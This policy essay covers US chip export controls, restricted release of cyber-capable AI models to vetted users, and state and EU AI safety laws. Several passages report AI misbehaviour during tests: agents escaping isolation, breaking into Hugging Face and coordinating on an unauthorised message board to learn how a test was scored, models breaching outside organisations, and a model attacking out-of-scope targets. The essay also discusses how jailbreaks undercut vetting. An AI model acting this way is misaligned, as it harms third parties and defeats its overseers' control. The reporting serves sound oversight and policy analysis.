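Megaspeed's finances show why checking shareholders may not be enough. bdnews24's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, lent money to Megaspeed in 2024 through Megaspeed's Malaysian company, Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix, which had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of that year, pledged its whole business as security. Apex and Speedmatrix are now on the Entity List. Alibaba says it will challenge the listing and that Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

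A lender with a claim on an entire business may have considerable influence over it without owning any shares. The November rule directs sellers to look for control as well as ownership, so a careful seller might now ask about such a loan. Sellers could still miss it if they check only the list of shareholders.

Nvidia's checks have drawn criticism from both parties in Congress. After the company's general counsel testified in December, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said it probably had controls suited to a maker of video-game chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). In November 2025, five months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate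 Banking Committee testimony* reports that Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of the government's investigations into Megaspeed, but couldn't recall when he heard about the "no sell" decision.

Huang now accepts that people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

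Even if all of this is true, it shows the weakness of a rule that depends on what a seller knows. Nvidia earns money from every sale and bears little of the harm if the chips end up in the wrong place, so it has little incentive to investigate its best customers. The November rule partly corrects this by presuming that the seller has knowledge when a data centre won't answer questions. But a smuggler can answer every question with forged paperwork, and detecting the forgery requires someone to go and count the chips.

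### Nvidia's lobbying

The evidence that Nvidia influenced export policy is stronger than the evidence that it interfered with the Megaspeed investigation. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got the measure removed from that year's defense bill. Banks says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Huang told Banks at the December 2026 hearing that he did not know the details of the bill.

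Huang also spent months lobbying for permission to sell the H200, a more capable version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers. The administration agreed in December 2025. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026, Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

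These approvals are hard to reconcile with the new limit on renting. They covered more than a thousand times the number of chips a Chinese company would have to rent to trigger the November rule, and BIS could not have switched the chips off after delivery. If the concern is what Chinese developers might train, selling them chips is riskier than renting chips to them.

Allegations against Lutnick are less well established. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* summarises a *New York Times* report that he tried to weaken the restrictions. It describes a data centre planned in Malaysia that would supply computing power to a Chinese technology company. The operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. House Democrats are investigating whether his family's Nvidia holdings affected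 his decisions. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

Competition creates reasons both to oppose chip controls and to support them. Nvidia and its data centre customers lose business when the rules tighten, so they have a reason to resist them. But rivalry with China gives politicians a reason to support the rules, because much of the burden falls on Chinese developers. Few legal restrictions on AI have this advantage, since most slow American developers instead.

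The same rivalry has narrowed the purpose of the checks. Egan and Heim wanted KYC to identify any developer approaching the frontier, American or foreign, and suggested that customers might one day have to show that they followed safe practices before renting chips. The November rule covers where a customer's parent company is based but not how the customer tests its models, so a reckless developer in California or London can rent as many chips as it can afford.

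### Would Chinese companies switch to Chinese chips?

Nvidia's main argument against tight controls is that they help its Chinese competitors. Huang told the Senate that America is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology. If Chinese developers can't buy or rent Nvidia chips, they will spend the money on Chinese ones, such as Huawei's Ascend. Huawei can then afford to improve them, and programmers will write more software for them. The United States would lose sales and eventually its power over the supply of chips.

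Egan and Heim, who have no commercial interest in selling chips, also support this argument. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers partly because it might push China to concentrate on its own technology or find computing power elsewhere. The argument also matters for safety, because a KYC check only works on customers who want what the supplier offers. American checks cannot reach a developer that moves to Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre.

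Supporters of controls can reply that China has been trying to build its own chip industry for many years and will continue whatever Nvidia is allowed to sell. Alibaba and ByteDance have also reportedly trained models on rented Nvidia chips abroad, which suggests that Chinese chips are not yet an adequate substitute.

The US government is also trying to restrict the alternative, Chinese-designed chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risks violating American export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips manufactured abroad. These measures may deter a bank in Malaysia from buying from Huawei, but they will have little effect on a company inside China that has no American business to lose.

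The reply is more convincing for the next few years than for the long run. As long as Chinese companies can't make enough good chips, limits on renting reduce what they can train. But each limit also gives them another reason to make better chips and more of them, and once they can make enough, the controls will do little to restrict them. Case-by-case licensing lets BIS allow some rentals to keep customers dependent on American chips, but nobody knows how many it will approve.

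### The defense bill in December 2026

In early December the November rule was in force, with comments open until 19 January 2027. Congress was considering going further through the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House approved its version in July, before the Senate had begun debating its own. Eastland reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip measures to the final text, though neither chamber had voted on it.

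The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions against remote access to chips in overseas data centres, which could reduce doubt about BIS's legal authority. The Match Act would further restrict the sale of chip-making equipment. The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.

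Nvidia and other companies had argued, through an industry group, that tracking was untested and perhaps technically impossible. On 30 November, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its own tracking software. The software can show where a chip is, so it could help catch a company that ships servers from Malaysia to China. But it can't reveal a Chinese developer who rents a chip in Malaysia over the internet, because the chip doesn't move.

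## Restricted release: AI models offered only to vetted users

Anthropic and OpenAI have started vetting users of models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only approved users get these abilities without heavy filtering. No law requires AI developers to check who uses their models, although the US government now requires chip sellers to ask who will use their chips. A company can set up such a scheme without waiting for legislation, but it can also loosen the scheme whenever it likes.

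### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

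Anthropic feared that attackers would use the same ability, so it offered the model only to defenders, through Project Glasswing. The first members were 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare.

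OpenAI aimed for wider access from the start. It launched its programme in February 2026 with an automated identity check for individuals, and in April it added tiers that gave more access to users who proved more about themselves. In August it split the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Anthropic merged Glasswing into a three-tier programme in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's help pages describe the five tiers roughly as follows.

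| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised mock attacks and the tools for them |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Mock attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems |
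| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work on several models, but not on GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra, and access to models trained for hacking |

Individuals applying to Anthropic must show a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says an outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI requires individuals to verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key, a small device that makes a stolen password useless on its own.

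Purpose is harder to check than identity. Applicants for Anthropic's lowest tier describe their security work and accept the terms. To qualify for Red Team Access, a small firm that clients pay to attack their systems needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report or client reference. An in-house team has to confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance.

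These checks can establish that an applicant is a real security firm, but not what it will later do with the model, so both companies also monitor approved users. To do this, Anthropic normally keeps records of what members do, though some customers are exempt. OpenAI checks whether the behaviour of GPT-6 Cyber, its newest hacking model, matches what the user has permission to do, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

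Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October to get a security key or lose access. The US government reviews applications for Specialized Access together with Anthropic, and the government's export-control order in June cut off vetted users of Mythos 5 along with everyone else.

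### The same model behind a filter

In April the restriction was simple, because the public had no version of Mythos Preview. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release would need very robust safeguards, and that it had not yet developed them and knew of no other developer that had. One week later it released Fable 5, a filtered version of Mythos 5, to everyone. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the release, so the safeguards were probably well advanced by 2 June, but the two announcements are still hard to reconcile.

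Since then, both companies have mostly sold the same model to two audiences. When Fable 5's classifiers blocked a risky cybersecurity or biology request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Ordinary users can still ask Anthropic's public models to review code or fix known flaws.

OpenAI followed a similar plan with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra broadly, with safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers got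 the model's most advanced cyber features at first. By late November, Daybreak Red customers could use Astra with fewer refusals, while Daybreak Blue customers still got the same safeguards as the public.

The filters make a large difference to users who ask openly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges that each required a multistage cyberattack, and ran each one five times per access tier. For an ordinary user, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point and the other 4 succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34.

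OpenAI ran a comparable test on requests such as getting past a login system. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for Daybreak Red, completed 95% of them. Shivam reports in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* that the general model it was built on completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2% for Daybreak Blue users. Users in the lower tiers at both companies therefore get little help with offensive work.

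Attackers won't always ask openly. When testers tried to trick Astra with jailbreaks, it refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor, The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports. That is a big improvement, but someone who can try repeatedly doesn't need good odds. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would work is

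1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

or 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and monitoring might get the account banned before the tenth. The calculation still shows how much the restriction depends on catching people who keep trying.

For most of these models, vetting depends on the classifiers, so it is not a separate layer of defense in depth. If the public can use a filtered version of a restricted model, a jailbreak gives an unvetted user much of what the vetting was meant to withhold, and both safeguards fail together. Withholding Mythos Preview from the public altogether avoided this weakness.

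Commercial pressure is a likely reason for the change, though nobody has shown that it was the main one. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. A developer that withholds its best model from the public gives up far more revenue than one that sells a filtered version.

### Time to fix the flaws

Restricted release is supposed to give defenders a head start. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the aim as getting strong AI to trusted defenders before attackers use similar abilities on a large scale. If a program's owner finds and repairs a flaw first, an attacker with an equally good model gains nothing by looking for it later.

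Between April and July, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these are rated high or critical in severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some partners. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, according to SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release*.

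Finding flaws in software protects users only if the flaws are then fixed. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) also rejects the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck examined a ledger of Anthropic's findings and counted 202 fixed flaws across 113 software projects. Withdrawn or duplicate findings outnumbered fixed ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received five reports from Mythos, only one of which was a confirmed vulnerability.

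These criticisms don't refute the larger figures. Most of the 129,000 flaws were in partners' own systems, where outsiders can't count the repairs, so they can't confirm the benefit either. According to Anthropic, one release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, which is some indirect evidence that repairs are happening. Anthropic agrees that checking, reporting and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them.

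### How long does the head start last?

The head start ends, at the latest, when attackers can download an equally capable open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones overall. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

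This would put the release of an equally capable open-weight model between early August and early November 2026, counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April. Defenders who joined later had less time before then.

| When defenders got access | Time left if the lag is 4 months | Time left if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April: about 50 organisations | 4 months | 7 months |
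| 2 June: about 150 more | 2 months | 5 months |
| 6 October: new tiers open to applicants | None | 1 month |

The last group also got a newer model, Mythos 5.1, whose extra abilities would take open-weight models longer to match. Each new model gives vetted users another head start. But a security team that joined in October may already have been facing attackers with a model similar to the April one.

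Fixing a flaw takes up much of this time. Suppose a software company takes one month to find a serious flaw and two months to confirm and repair it, and its customers take another three months to install the repair. The total is six months, so a seven-month lag leaves a month to spare, while a four-month lag leaves many customers exposed for two months. A better model shortens the search for the flaw but does much less to speed up installation, which depends on the customers.

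The lag is only a rough guide to the real head start, which could be longer or shorter. Epoch's figure averages over many abilities, so an open-weight model could be far behind overall but nearly level at finding one type of flaw. Developers can also tune a model to do well on public tests without making it as useful in a real attack.

Instead of waiting for an open-weight model, attackers could jailbreak a public model or use another company's model with weaker safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies might release them without protection against misuse. An OpenAI model reached that company's Critical level less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared, though the two companies use different criteria.

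The head start is also longer because some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. An attacker with an open-weight model also needs the computing power to run it and enough skill to turn its output into a successful break-in. The defenders' advantage therefore fades gradually, which is one reason for them to start with software that millions of people use.

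### Fraudulent accounts

The lag also depends on how well developers keep rivals from copying their models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and of training their own models on the answers. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach, so no single account would necessarily look suspicious.

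The accusation concerned ordinary accounts, so it isn't evidence that vetting fails. It may even support vetting, because opening 24,000 accounts would be much harder if each one required a passport and a live selfie. Restricting a model to vetted users also makes it harder to copy. However, a determined state could get round these checks by recruiting people with genuine passports or working through a registered security company.

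An outsider can also reach a restricted model through someone who already has access. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group of unauthorised people had been using Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's contractors, and Anthropic said it was investigating. Kevin Kirkwood, who runs security at the software company Exabeam, told SC Media that adding more partners to Glasswing would make access harder to control and increase the damage if controls failed.

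Both companies have responded by protecting accounts as well as checking applicants. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires company-controlled devices, background checks and phishing-resistant logins. From 15 December it will also require these logins for Defense Access. These measures make a stolen password less useful, but an approved employee can still misuse the model until monitoring detects it.

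### Break-ins during testing

Release restrictions apply to customers, but some of the most serious incidents of 2026 did not involve customers. In July, OpenAI was testing agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. The agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that OpenAI took days to discover this and that the agents also entered other services.

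OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to Shivam, the company had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks, and said the models broke in while trying to get the test's solutions.

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, alongside reports from two outside groups, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems) and Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 took part in the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring program operated, not to steal the answers.

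Anthropic had similar failures. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes break-ins by three models during incorrectly set up tests dating back to April. One of them, Mythos 5, was available only to vetted partners, yet during testing it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

Checking customers could not have prevented any of this. Testers also have a good reason to reduce a model's refusals, since they want to find out what it could do for an attacker who got past them. This removes one technical safeguard while the release rules don't yet apply, so safety depends almost entirely on the isolated environment. Delaying a release might increase this risk if the developer spends the extra months running the model internally.

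A rule covering development would close more of the gap. The development licence that Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 could include standards for isolating models during tests. OpenAI has so far relied on its own measures. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening its monitoring and containment at every stage of training, and it paused some training while it did so.

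OpenAI then tested whether Astra would enter decoy systems it had no permission to use. The National CIO Review reports that Astra kept to its assigned task, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried to enter the decoys in 56% of comparable tests. The UK's AI Security Institute got the opposite ranking in a simulation. After it switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, a pre-release Astra attacked out-of-scope targets without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Since the two tests rank the same models differently, neither is much of a guide to what Astra would do in an untested situation.

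### Who gets left out?

Vetting also lets a few companies decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios calls this a new centre of power in cybersecurity, where access to models now matters alongside talent and data. A security firm inside the programme can find flaws in its customers' systems sooner than a competitor outside it. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told SC Media in June that everyone else was "still outside the club".

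The entry requirements favour large organisations. A big bank already has certificates, background checks and a legal department, while a two-person firm may have to spend weeks collecting evidence. Independent researchers cannot apply for either company's higher tiers for mock attacks. Because the US government helps review Specialized Access, a foreign company that tests power grids may need US approval to use the model with the fewest restrictions.

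Restrictions can also make everyone less safe if they hold back defenders more than attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders found that leading models often refused their requests. Some researchers say that Daybreak Blue puts them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch. This complaint will become stronger as open-weight models catch up with the leading models.

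The companies have responded partly with funding. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for Glasswing and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces another $35 million in credits for open-source work. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. Prices have also fallen. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), while Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists its successor at $8.

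Access has also widened. Individuals can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, so most of them may not have access yet.

Restricted release can help people who never have access to the model, because they benefit from the repairs that vetted users make. If OpenAI or a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in Linux, the repair can protect a hospital in Nairobi as well as a bank in New York. It therefore made sense to begin with the companies whose software everyone uses, even though most of them were already rich. But the hospital still has to install the repair, and a published repair can show attackers where the flaw was. An organisation with a small technical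 staff may be in more danger than before until it installs the repair. The repairs also don't protect any software of its own that no partner has examined.

Letting in more defenders would answer much of this objection, but each new member adds an account that an attacker could steal. The companies that currently make this trade-off earn money from wider access. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind. In early December, Anthropic was still choosing the members itself, and the US government was involved only in the highest tier.

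## Audit and transparency laws: late start dates and industry influence

Anthropic and OpenAI vet their users voluntarily, and no outside body has to check how well they do it. Legislators have begun to require outside checks on developers' broader safety work. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers of the largest models publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the European Union has similar rules. Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit. The state laws let developers decide whether to release a model, but are meant to help outsiders find out whether a company's technical safeguards are as good as it claims.

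### Four laws compared

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), set the pattern for the other states. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Each of these companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects its model weights from theft. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally, which restrictions on customers can't reduce.

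The law sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic later used the same threshold in its draft bill. Besides the dangers listed in that bill, the law covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without human supervision.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of this. The EU's AI Act places comparable duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Mondaq notes that this lower threshold covers more models.

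| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 | August 2024 |
| Yearly independent audit? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Who enforces it? | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office | Attorney General and the state emergency agency | The European Commission's AI Office |
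| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

In all three states, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

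The state fines are tiny for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same developer $600 million. The AI Office can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which none of the three state laws allows. Injured people cannot sue under the state laws when a developer breaks its framework, but they might use the breach as evidence of negligence, much as Bowen Wan's parents are using OpenAI's published rules.

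Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor examines whether the developer has met the law's framework requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the models are safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises without taking notes.

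An audit like this could still catch a company that skips promised tests because a rival is about to overtake it. However, the law lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company under pressure can therefore weaken its promises instead of breaking them, and the auditor would find nothing wrong.

California has no audit requirement, but in 2026 it passed two laws to prepare for one. CIO Dive explains that SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems, while AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The Office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, says the law's framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January. The two laws may help Illinois more than California at first, because developers covered by the Illinois law will need qualified auditors in 2028.

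### Eighteen months before the first audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, almost 18 months before audits begin on 1 January 2028. METR measures AI progress by the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that this length was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the delay leaves time for

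18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 doublings

which is growth by a factor of 2^4.5, or about 23. If the best model could do one day's work when Pritzker signed the law, its successor could do a month's work by the time the audits began. With a doubling time of seven months, METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, the growth would be about sixfold.

Developers don't have to start hiring auditors until January 2028, so the first audit reports will come after that. However, a model's danger doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do, and METR considers its measurements unreliable for the longest tasks. Developers also have to review their frameworks every year, so the audit should stay relevant for longer than a fixed test written in 2026.

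The 10^26 threshold will probably become outdated sooner. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that computing keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold eventually covers models far behind the frontier. Mondaq cites a projection that the number of models above the threshold will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing power.

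California's Department of Technology will review the definitions each year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York could move faster because, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), its new office can add reporting requirements through its own regulations.

The EU took much longer. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT launched. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so the European Parliament and national governments added them during negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began a year later. The Commission could not fine developers of these models until 2 August 2026, more than five years after its proposal. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

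Stricter duties for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit, were also due to apply in August 2026. National Law Review reported that an amending law moved them to December 2027. The law also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline it postponed.

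SB 53 took effect less than a year after it was introduced, which shows that a legislature can act quickly. But it largely required leading developers to continue what they were doing. According to its opening section, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Slow legislation does less damage when the rule concerns information rather than a particular technology. A duty to report deaths or a loss of control doesn't need rewriting each time models improve. An employee can also warn the authorities about a danger nobody foresaw when the law passed. California has required incident reports and protected whistleblowers since January 2026. Tam notes that Connecticut has passed a narrower law focused on internal reporting and whistleblower protection.

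The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, but California's law may not have required the company to report it. Nobody was hurt, and there were no reports of damage close to $1 billion. The only other category that might apply covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents' unauthorised message board might fit, but OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue that it didn't.

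According to its list of amendments, the California Legislature narrowed an earlier draft of SB 53 by limiting certain categories of incident to those that result in harm. In those categories, the change excludes near misses, which are often the most useful incidents to report because they reveal a weakness while there is still time to fix it.

The legislature also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. The specific protections in Illinois cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a concern to the company anonymously, and the company must update them monthly on its response. A product engineer who notices that colleagues have skipped a safety test would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

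### What would prove capture?

When Pritzker signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president hadn't passed a similar law because many of them were "captive to special interests", according to the Daily Herald. Politicians often make this accusation when they dislike a decision. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), ask for more evidence. Someone who alleges capture should show that:

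- there is a clear account of what the public interest requires, which others can challenge with evidence
- the policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's
- the industry meant this to happen, and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

Regulatory capture is called strong when the public would be better off without the rule, and weak when the industry makes the rule less useful but the public still benefits.

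According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, California's SB 1047 would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid critical harms, such as mass casualties. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure to take that care caused such a harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

But it is harder to show that the veto harmed the public. Newsom said the bill regulated models by their cost and size, and could miss smaller models used in risky settings. Many critics had made similar objections to its threshold. Elon Musk supported the bill even though it would have regulated his own company. The industry's campaign could plausibly have caused the veto, but the claim of capture also requires showing that the bill would have worked.

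The evidence is stronger for the amendments to later bills. California cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* records the same cut for a first violation in New York, and a cut from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The public interest is easier to specify here, because a fine should cost a company more than it saves by breaking the law. Delaying a major release by a few days could easily cost a leading developer more than $1 million.

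Technology companies and their trade groups had opposed the New York bill, and the New York Law Journal (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul pressed for much lower penalties. That is reasonable evidence of weak capture, though the public record doesn't show whether the industry asked her to do it. She may also have wanted New York's law to match California's. Even with the lower penalties, the public learns more about developers than it would without the law.

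In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked the European Commission to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years. The delay of 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems gave them much of what they wanted. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late, so officials had a practical reason to postpone the duties.

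### Endorsements and campaign money

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, and Anthropic had earlier endorsed SB 53. An endorsement alone doesn't prove regulatory capture, because a company may support a rule that is good for the public. But it may also support one that places little burden on it. On the day the Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to match the three state laws, so it evidently expected to be able to comply.

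The state laws are unlikely to entrench the leading companies in the way critics feared licensing would, because the laws' most demanding duties apply only to large developers. A company could more plausibly gain by endorsing a moderate bill, since it can then help shape the bill and may avoid a stricter one.

Campaign spending is better evidence of what companies want. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. This spending doesn't prove that any legislator changed a vote. But other legislators can see how much opponents of regulation spent against Bores, and some may decide not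 to propose a similar bill.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

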